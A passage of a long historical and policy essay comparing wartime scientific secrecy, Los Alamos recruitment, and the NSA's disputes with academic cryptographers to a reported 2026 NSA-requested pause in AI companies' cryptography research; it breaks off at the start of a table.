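In 2012 the US patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions of economic importance. According to Gross, lawyers' and patent owners' groups replied that this would discourage research or drive it out of the US patent system. The behaviour of small firms after 1945 fits that prediction, although those firms mostly changed field or stopped patenting.

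### Scientists without foreign journals

The claim about AI mainly concerns scientific papers rather than patents. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied what happened to scientists when the First World War cut them off from research in enemy countries. They used entry stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long journals took to arrive after publication. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27.

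Scientists from different countries also met far less often. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries organised a boycott of their colleagues in Germany and the other defeated states. The boycott officially lasted until 1926.

Scientists soon lost touch with work on the other side. The share of their citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85 per cent relative to the share going to research from their own country. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately. Scientists were therefore probably unaware of the new work, since if they had left it out from patriotism, they would have cited the older papers less as well.

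Iaria and colleagues followed the output of 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing fields that had relied on leading research from enemy countries with fields that had relied on leading research from home. In American biochemistry, 32 per cent of pre-war citations to leading research went to countries that would be on the other side in the war, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent in American biology. After 1914, biochemists published about a third fewer papers in top journals each year than they would have if their output had kept pace with biologists' output. Italian physicists, who relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55 per cent less than would be expected in a field that relied only on leading research from home.

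The quality of the research also fell. Scientists who had depended on enemy research produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

Scientists of above-median productivity lost between 5 and 15 times as many papers as those below the median. This was partly because they had more papers to lose, so the gap was smaller in percentage terms. Access to the very best work also mattered more than access to good work. The estimated effect of depending on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers was more than twice that of depending on the top 3 per cent.

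War could have reduced output in other ways, but the result held when the authors excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for national death rates. It also appeared within the United States, where there was no fighting. The authors could not separate the loss of journals from the loss of conferences and friendships, so the figures probably overstate the effect of a ban on papers alone.

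### From wartime science to AI

Some of the harm from secrecy orders came from lost patent rights and sales, which a limit on papers would not cause. An AI company barred from publishing a training method can still use it and sell the resulting model. The wartime firms' move away from restricted fields is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would do the same. The loss of citations is more relevant, because it concerns people who needed the information and could not get it.

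The evidence from the First World War supports both sides of the argument. Each camp lost access to the other's work, whereas a country that restricted only its own papers could still read foreign ones. Foreign researchers who depend on American results would then be most like the American biochemists, and slowing them down may be the purpose of the rule. But American researchers who could no longer read one another's work would be in a similar position. They might lose little if the government let them share it privately, as the wartime contractors could. Universities and startups outside such an arrangement would probably do worse.

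If scientists depend most on the top 1 per cent of papers, a rule that held back only one paper in a hundred could still do considerable damage if reviewers withheld the most important ones.

The evidence from the two wars does not show how many researchers would leave a country that restricted publication. An American firm could hardly move its laboratory abroad in 1942, and by law it needed permission to seek foreign patents. AI researchers can move more easily, so a restriction today could cause emigration in addition to the losses these studies measured.

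AI results also lose their value faster than the inventions in these studies. The modern secrecy orders lasted about four years on average, far longer than the estimated 90-day American lead in AI. Most AI findings would probably be out of date long before such an order expired. Rivals and domestic researchers might rediscover many of them within months, which would reduce both the security benefit of a restriction and its harm at home. These studies can't show how much harm a three-month delay would do in AI. The secrecy orders that lasted less than a year did no measurable damage, but the patents they covered would have been unpublished for that long anyway.

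## Recruiting physicists into secret nuclear laboratories

Physicists tried to restrict publication of their own work in 1939, before any government asked them to. By 1945 the laboratories that built the atomic bomb required their staff to work in secret, and they still required it after the war, when staff were free to leave. The laboratories' efforts to keep and replace their scientists show how researchers reacted to jobs in which they could publish little.

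### Physicists who hid their own results

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in New York, learned that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the chain reaction might power a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Szilard wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He regarded publication as basic to scientific morality and thought a bomb unlikely, but in March he gave way to his colleagues and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

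Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open international science, and he and his colleagues doubted that every laboratory would honour the pact. They also risked losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. After the refusal, the Columbia physicists published too. Joliot's next paper, in April 1939, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

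Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe, and this time he considered how keeping results secret would hurt young scientists. He suggested to the US government's uranium committee that physicists who had not yet established a reputation should receive extra pay for withholding papers, much like the premium Stern later estimated for biologists. The committee left any censorship to the scientists.

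In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a review of fission papers before publication through the National Research Council. Journal editors agreed to send him the papers, and his committee consulted specialists by post about which were safe to print. It circulated sensitive papers to a few researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates so that the authors would get credit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research. In letters from the 1940s described by APS News (2024), three leading physicists debated when to release the withheld work.

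At least one of the hidden results was important. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but complied when a senior colleague at Columbia made the same request. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and abandoned it, and they never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. French and British scientists working in England also dismissed carbon, so the secrecy kept the finding from allies too.

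The disappearance of nuclear research from journals was itself a clue to secret work. TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He could infer from the missing articles that the subject mattered, but not how to build a bomb, and Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western work separately.

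### Information that is secret from the start

During the war, the physicists' scheme quickly gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, which strictly limited what each worker could know. This was the first of three periods in historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that scientists and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. Vannevar Bush, who had directed much of America's wartime research, warned President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not hide science from Russia without also hiding it from most American scientists.

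Congress nevertheless made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the programme. The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, and the penalties for publishing such data included death. The category covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the fissionable material they need, and on using that material to generate power. People often call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it, while most classified information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should.

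Wellerstein (2012) points out in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that the Act did not make clear whether it applied to people with no connection to the government. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had already run into this problem. None of them had worked on the bomb, but in late 1945 they pieced together much of its physics from published sources and wrote a book to show that scientific secrecy was futile. One chapter described implosion, the still-classified method used in the Nagasaki bomb. They voluntarily sent the manuscript to the War Department, which objected to the passage, and they agreed to cut it. Later, an FBI agent asked for the names of everyone who had received the original manuscript.

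The book finally appeared in late 1948, but its contents were out of date and hardly anyone noticed it. Around the same time, Robert Vought, who had worked on it as a graduate student, had to defend himself at a security clearance hearing, where his work on the book counted against him. A young physicist who heard about the case could reasonably have concluded that writing about nuclear weapons was risky even for someone outside the secret laboratories.

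### Departures from Los Alamos

Scientists began leaving Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, before the summer of 1945 ended. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes a "mass exodus", which universities encouraged by offering large salaries. All eight scientists who led the technical divisions, including Fermi and Hans Bethe, left between November 1945 and February 1946, according to the laboratory's official history, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History* (1961).

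About 3,000 people did technical work at Los Alamos in October 1945. The new director, Norris Bradbury, planned for a staff about a third that size, mainly because of a housing shortage. The army was about to discharge some 1,600 young soldiers with scientific training, who had lived in barracks, and many of the civilians who replaced them would want family homes. In 1946 the laboratory assigned about 150 people, or an eighth of its staff, to bomb tests at Bikini in the Pacific, which implies a total of about 1,200. Because the cut was planned mainly around housing, it is weak evidence about whether secrecy drove scientists away.

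The loss of experienced people did some damage. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, the army concluded that Los Alamos could no longer keep implosion bombs ready for use, at least for a time. But in the summer of 1946 the laboratory supplied two such bombs for the Bikini tests, and they worked almost exactly as efficiently as the earlier ones. The remaining staff could still build an established design, although the tests don't show how quickly they could invent a new one.

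People had many reasons to leave. Carson Mark, who stayed, recalled in Los Alamos Science that most of the well-known scientists could hardly wait to return to the places where they felt they belonged. Soldiers drafted out of college wanted to finish their degrees, according to Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues*. Many residents disliked living under army administration, and a severe water shortage in the winter of 1945–46 persuaded more of them to go.

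Secrecy also discouraged people from working at the laboratory. In a talk to senior staff on 1 October 1945, Bradbury said that other employers could offer homes nearer to civilisation, a predictable future and "work which may be published". He feared that strict security rules might make it impossible to work there. He also reported that many people would prefer not to learn secrets if they could not use them later in a university. His account is useful evidence because he was trying to hire these people at the time, but he did not say how much secrecy mattered compared with the other drawbacks.

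### What it took to keep staff

Bradbury thought that good scientists would stay only if the work interested them. He asked each division to propose fundamental research that might be only distantly related to weapons, as a good industrial laboratory would. By the end of 1946 staff were studying cosmic rays, building a large particle accelerator and completing an experimental reactor.

The laboratory also had to pay more. During the war it had hired people on the principle that they should neither gain nor lose financially, which no longer worked once other employers were bidding for them. Managers waived the old salary limits case by case until new scales took effect in February 1946. Even so, Bradbury believed that no salary would persuade many of them to stay. But many scientists turned down higher offers elsewhere because they liked the work or the mountains, felt loyal to the laboratory,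 or thought the country needed them.

Some of the extra pay clearly had nothing to do with secrecy. The laboratory offered higher wages for the Bikini tests because they involved overseas duty and few scientists expected to learn much from them. Until May 1946, it also paid machinists an extra $100 a month if their families lived elsewhere. Secrecy may have raised salaries in general too, but we cannot separate its cost from that of isolation and competition using the records.

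Ties with universities let the laboratory use people who would not work there full time. Some senior scientists left strongly opposed to taking any further part in classified work, especially on weapons, but a larger number were willing to help, and many returned as consultants. In July 1946 the laboratory invited western universities to send graduate students to do their thesis research there, which the universities could assess under suitable conditions. A conference the following month brought in 57 outsiders, including consultants and staff from other Manhattan Project laboratories.

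Scientists could also ask for permission to publish. By the end of 1946 the laboratory had considered about 1,000 documents for release and rejected about 700 at the first stage. It had obtained approval for roughly 250, of which about 50 had appeared in journals or had permission to appear. A straightforward case took about two weeks, a delay few academic authors would mind, so the main obstacle was how much remained secret.

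Authors still complained. Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, explained how scientists themselves judged what the government could declassify. The introduction was written for readers who had waited helplessly while the system handled their papers, in the hope of making the process less "mysterious and aggravating".

Secret work could still have readers. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes how scientists in the national laboratories formed a "classified community" with its own conferences, publications and committees, and accepted secrecy out of pragmatism and patriotism. In a classified journal, colleagues with security clearances can check a paper, build on it and credit its author. This restores part of what a scientist loses by not publishing openly, but it is less help in getting a university job, because most of the people making the appointment cannot read the work.

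Many scientists who later worked at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory in New Mexico, said that classified work had cut them off from mainstream research, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation. Some academics refused to send them drafts of papers. One scientist's doctoral adviser had warned that taking a job at Los Alamos would mean being lost to civilisation for ever. These scientists took the jobs anyway, so their complaints show that secrecy had drawbacks, but they don't show how many others it deterred.

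### Secrecy, peace and loyalty

Los Alamos continued to recruit despite its secrecy, but secrecy probably helped to change who worked there. In November 1946 Bradbury told the new Commission that most of the senior scientists had returned to universities or taken new academic posts. Less famous colleagues had taken over their responsibilities, and scientists new to the bomb programme had joined. He judged that the laboratory's technical standard remained high, though below its extraordinary wartime level. Bradbury was arguing for the laboratory's future, so he had reason to present it favourably.

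The timing of the departures suggests that the end of the war mattered more than secrecy. Staff worked under strict secrecy during the war but began leaving in large numbers only after the victory over Japan. The first departures came about a year before the Atomic Energy Act became law, so the Act cannot have caused them, although fear of what Congress might do may have contributed. But staff may have disliked secrecy all along and tolerated it out of patriotism until the emergency was over. We can't fully separate the two causes without comparing a similar laboratory that dropped its restrictions in 1945.

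Loyalty investigations also reduced the supply of scientists, because a physicist willing to work in secret could not do so if the government refused a clearance. These investigations were partly a consequence of secrecy, since an employer with secrets must decide whom to trust with them. But losing a clearance prevented a physicist from doing the work, whereas a ban on publishing only prevented them from sharing it.

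The best-known loss was Qian Xuesen, who worked at the California Institute of Technology, not in the nuclear laboratories, and later headed China's missile programme. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of Communist ties, which he denied. Qian decided to return to China, but officials detained him and then prevented him from leaving for five years, partly because of the technical knowledge he would take with him. He could still publish during that time, and his textbook *Engineering Cybernetics* came out in 1954, the year before he left.

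### Where else a physicist could go

A physicist who wanted to design nuclear weapons in 1947 had almost no alternative to the Atomic Energy Commission. The government controlled the uranium and plutonium, the sites where people worked with them and most of the jobs. The Pennsylvania physicists could describe implosion but could not test it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) discuss classifying AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act and likewise note that atomic weapons needed infrastructure that the government could supply. In AI, private companies in several countries own the equipment and employ the researchers, so departures from Los Alamos may understate how many AI researchers would leave under a similar system.

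Physicists who were happy to change subject had better alternatives than AI researchers who depend on a frontier lab's computing power. In 1945 universities were competing to hire these physicists, and some universities owned equipment that the secret laboratories needed. The University of Wisconsin took back a particle accelerator that Los Alamos had borrowed and could not buy, so Los Alamos had to build its own.

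## The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1975 to 2000

Unlike a weapons physicist in 1947, a cryptographer in the 1970s could do leading research with a university post and access to a computer. Yet the NSA had held a near-monopoly on the subject in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970, according to a 1981 internal NSA lecture, since declassified. Civilian demand for encryption was low during those years, and outsiders published little about it. Then oil companies, banks and computer makers began to worry about the security of their data, and university researchers took up the subject.

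In November 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and Whitfield Diffie, his student, published the first open account of public-key encryption. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to that user, and keeps secret a second key that unscrambles it. Two people can therefore communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a practical version, known as RSA. Its security depends on how extremely hard it is to work out two very large prime numbers from their product, even though multiplying them is easy.

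*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an official agency history, shows that the NSA looked hard for a way to keep such work out of print. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) set out the agency's reasons. Publication might lead foreign governments to adopt encryption that the NSA could not break, or to realise that their existing codes were weak. It might also endanger American codes, which had to last for decades. Some encryption machines still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War. The 1981 lecturer added that the Soviet Union already knew too much to gain from some of this information, but that it could be extremely valuable to other countries.

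### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was planning a conference with several papers on cryptography, including work by Hellman's group. Meyer warned that presenting the papers might break the law on arms exports, which covered encryption. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that applying the law to research would be unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle this, according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*.

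The conference went ahead that October. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support, and the government took no action. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative, but Johnson's history shows that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, which was considering it along with others.

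Secrecy orders had more legal force. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. The same month, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle applied for one on the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. About six months later the patent office ordered both applicants to keep their inventions secret, and Davida could tell only federal agents how his device worked.

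The NSA's experts disagreed about whether to impose a secrecy order on Nicolai's scrambler. The agency's research and communications security directorates opposed the order, and one official pointed out that many similar systems were already public. The directorate that intercepted foreign communications wanted the order, and the agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". This account comes from an internal NSA article that a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

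Both groups protested publicly. The patent office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. A 1980 report by the U.S. Congress found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, so publicity was probably the inventors' best defence. The orders lasted only two and six months, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues later found that orders lasting less than a year had no measurable effect on follow-on research.

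### Who should pay for cryptography research

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much of the academic research that worried the NSA. In 1977 an NSF official agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

The arrangement came under strain in the summer of 1980, when Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He warned that publishing the likely results would seriously damage national security and suggested that the two researchers ask the NSA for support instead. That August the dispute reached the front page of *The New York Times*, as Landau recounted in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*.

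The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980, on condition that he let the foundation review any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. After MIT and the NSF agreed on different terms, Rivest received a grant in September 1981, about 13 months after Inman's letter.

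The quarrel therefore delayed funding but did not end it. It may have increased the money available, because the NSA started its own grant programme for unclassified research and made the first award in fiscal year 1982. Hellman, one of the agency's best-known critics, was among the first applicants.

### From a draft law to voluntary review

Inman first wanted a new law. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, and violators could be imprisoned for up to five years. Congress and the Carter administration were trying to reduce military control over trade, and the bill made no progress. One part of the agency had argued for doing nothing, because a public debate might prompt other countries, especially in the developing world, to buy better encryption.

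He then tried persuasion. In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, he warned of "serious dangers" from the uncontrolled spread of cryptographic information and asked academics for a dialogue. An earlier meeting with sceptical professors at Berkeley had gone badly until a university administrator asked them to suppose the admiral was telling the truth and consider what they would do about it.

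The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 it recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return the papers promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but would be free to ignore its decision.

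Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and thought that businesses without good encryption endangered the country more than published papers did.

The NSA objected to very few papers. According to Wallerstein, authors had submitted about 46 by 1982, and the agency thought two of them had implications for national security. It reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (January 1988) puts the total by 1982 at 35, also with changes requested to two. On these figures, the agency objected to between 4 and 6 per cent of papers. By 1988 the total had passed 500, and the NSA would say only that it had sought changes to "a small number". At least one researcher had left work unpublished at its request.

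As far as these accounts show, the system had little effect on where cryptographers worked, and Landau found that relations with the agency had become fairly comfortable. But it was about as mild as prepublication review can be, since it caused almost no delay and authors could refuse to take part. The reviewers were experts in the subject, and in 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. AI research is too large a field to have the advantages of that small scale. The figures also leave out authors who avoided sensitive topics, and some computer scientists told Landau that even voluntary review had a chilling effect.

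NSA officials worried that the system might miss a "blockbuster" paper that reported a radical breakthrough. A journal could accept such a paper while the agency was still reading it.

The government continued to impose secrecy orders after voluntary review began. In July 1986 Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret information. The following January the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. By then the three had described the method at universities and conferences in several countries. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and the patent office withdrew the order within two days. Shamir later thanked the NSA for its help. The order would have restricted Israelis who had done the work in Israel with Israeli money. That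 risk gives foreign researchers a good reason to avoid applying for patents in the United States first.

### The Corson report and Directive 189

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument about how much American science the Soviet Union was acquiring. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported on whether the government should restrict scientific communication. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that relying on secrecy would discourage research and weaken American technology enough to harm national security. It preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead through open research. It accepted limited controls on a few fast-moving technologies that had direct military uses and that the Soviet Union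 could not easily get elsewhere.

President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should use classification where control was needed. The fundamental research exclusion in US export rules comes from this directive. The administration acknowledged that Soviet bloc intelligence services targeted universities, but argued that the country's security also depended on scientific leadership, which required conditions that encouraged creativity, including the free exchange of ideas.

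Corson's panel and the Reagan administration thought restrictions would make talented people less productive, whether or not anyone left. Their argument therefore differed from that of critics who predict an exodus. It was a judgement about how science works, and they did not measure the loss.

### Export controls on software

The directive protected research findings but left encryption products under export control. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. The NSA advised on which products to allow. Diffie and Landau argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the government had lost control of research but found it could still control the use of encryption. Diffie was a party to the dispute, though the paper credits the government for its successes.

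The rules limited the length of the secret key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys. Under a 1992 deal, companies could easily export certain products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month by trying every key. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own civilian standard, would take 65,536 times as long, or more than 5,000 years on the same machine.

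American customers also received weaker security. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and they often sold the same weak version everywhere because a separate, stronger version for Americans was expensive to produce and would have reminded foreign customers that theirs was worse. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reported that Microsoft and others pressed for change, while the NSA and the FBI publicly defended the limits.

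The controls affected researchers because they covered code as well as finished products. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy with keys much longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before the case was dropped. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government, which claimed control over code only in electronic form, did not object.

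Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court. He argued that the constitutional right to free speech allowed him to publish the code of a new encryption method online without a licence. Two courts agreed, but the appeals court withdrew its decision so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened, because the government loosened its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. According to Diffie and Landau, most researchers before Bernstein had ignored the law, which may help explain why few of them felt they had to leave.

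The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. It allowed freer export of 56-bit products in 1998, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits. In January 2000 it largely dropped the limits on key length. Companies could sell mass-market products abroad after a single review, and people who published open-source code only had to notify the authorities. The European Union removed its internal controls that June, and the United States responded by ending licence requirements for exports to EU members and several other countries.

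### Did the cryptographers leave?

There is good evidence that companies outside the United States sold many encryption products. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that found about 1,952 products in 33 countries, although this total doesn't separate American products from foreign ones. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, up from 656 at the end of 1997.

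These counts don't show how many of the products existed because of American controls. According to the NSA lecture, most commercial encryption equipment came from overseas, particularly Switzerland, long before the disputes of the 1970s. The spread of the internet would also have created foreign suppliers without the controls. But the controls gave those suppliers customers who wanted stronger security than American companies could sell them.

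Some American companies moved encryption work abroad. RSA Data Security, which sold the MIT researchers' method, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 to supply strong encryption that it could not freely export from the United States. It hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australian programmers who had already written a widely used encryption library, so nobody had to emigrate to do the work.

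OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, is a similar case. Theo de Raadt ran the project from Calgary, and Canadian law allowed it to distribute strong encryption worldwide. The project kept its cryptographic development outside the United States to avoid American export rules. De Raadt already lived in Canada when he started the project in 1995, so this was also not a case of a researcher leaving the United States. The United States lost the chance to host the project, and programmers living there could not contribute to its cryptography.

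Products and some programming jobs moved abroad, but there is little sign that researchers did. Davida had more reason than most to leave, yet he ran a cryptography centre at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee until he retired in 2010, according to MDWiki's *George Davida*. Diffie was working for Sun Microsystems in California in 2000. Both were well known and had good jobs, so younger researchers may have behaved differently. Nobody seems to have counted the students who chose another subject or the foreign cryptographers who decided not to come to the United States.

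Researchers probably stayed because they could still publish papers. The 1977 letter failed, the secrecy orders of 1978 soon ended, and authors could ignore the NSA's advice after 1981. The severe restrictions of the 1990s applied mainly to sales and software. This history therefore supports the claim that restrictions can push business abroad, but it provides little evidence of what cryptographers would have done if the government had banned their papers.

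### What the NSA gained

Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls but judged that the controls had prevented the widespread use of encryption for 40 of their 50 years. Even weak encryption would have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and this is difficult when they are scrambled. While few people used encryption, a scrambled message also stood out as interesting. Each year of delay therefore left the agency with more messages it could read, although the value of what it learned remains secret.

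This left Americans with weaker protection for their own communications. The National Academies' 1996 study concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended looser export controls. Thirteen of the panel's 16 experts had received security clearances, so it is hard to argue that the panel reached its conclusion without knowing the secret evidence.

The NSA must also protect American communications, and open research helped it do so. According to Johnson, the NSA later used RSA to exchange keys in its own secure telephones. By the late 1990s the agency supported looser export rules, as *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes. Inman also changed his mind. Sean (2015) quotes him in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* as saying that, in hindsight, he would have been more interested in how quickly the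 academics could make their systems available.

### The secret British discovery

British government cryptographers discovered public-key encryption before the Americans but told nobody outside the intelligence agencies. James Ellis, of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was theoretically possible. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks invented a version of RSA, and a few months later Malcolm Williamson found an equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's method. GCHQ revealed this work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*).

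Secrecy kept the idea of public-key encryption from the public for about six years, until Diffie and Hellman found it independently. Secrecy also meant that few people could see the idea's potential. In 1981 the NSA lecturer was still listing practical drawbacks, such as the sender's inability to decrypt a message after encrypting it, and called one workaround "a clumsy business". Researchers and companies outside government later made public-key encryption the basis of secure commerce on the internet.

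Britain gained little from inventing public-key cryptography first. Bomgardner notes in *Non-Secret Encryption* that Diffie and Hellman received the 2015 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. American companies sold the early products. A British announcement in 1973 might not have created a British industry, since few businesses then had computers that needed to exchange secret messages. But secrecy removed any chance of one, without any of the three inventors having to leave the country.

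## The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research

After 1981, cryptographers could ignore the NSA's advice and publish anyway. In late 2026 the agency reportedly went further, asking American AI companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. A pause is stricter than a publication restriction because it stops researchers from making the discoveries. Two of the companies have confirmed that they found weaknesses in current encryption and are keeping the details secret, but nearly everything known about the pause comes from unnamed sources.

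### What the companies and the government have confirmed

Public-key encryption is secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, so progress in mathematics can threaten it. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it said an internal model had produced. The release worried some leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. On 30 November Anthropic announced results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum encryption standards. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break RSA and other widely used systems.

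On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems now in use and added to a "significant threat", according to the extract in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Yet in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House and the government's cybersecurity agency reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, because the NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later.

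Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, then urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. British officials confirmed the undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

The fullest public account is the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI released on 5 December. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, independently of the other company, mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used online. These flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results that Anthropic had just published.

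The companies said that they had promptly told the government and had worked closely with it to decide how much to reveal and when. They have limited who can see the findings, and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries secret. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This is voluntary withholding, the mildest kind of publication restriction, although the government had some input into the decision. The companies might have withheld much of the material anyway, since researchers who find a security flaw often wait to publish until others have had time to fix it. The statement does not mention a pause.

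### What unnamed sources reported

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios, that private talks between the Trump administration and the AI companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a government AI standards centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

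The public learned of this in stages, which *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) sets out in order. On 30 November The Information published *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its models on problems that could undermine cryptography, and to share any such work only with people who needed to know. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026).

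According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team. Three days later, Reuters also named Google and described the rules the NSA was considering. The table shows when each company reportedly stopped and how it has responded.

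| Company | When it reportedly stopped | Basis for the report | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
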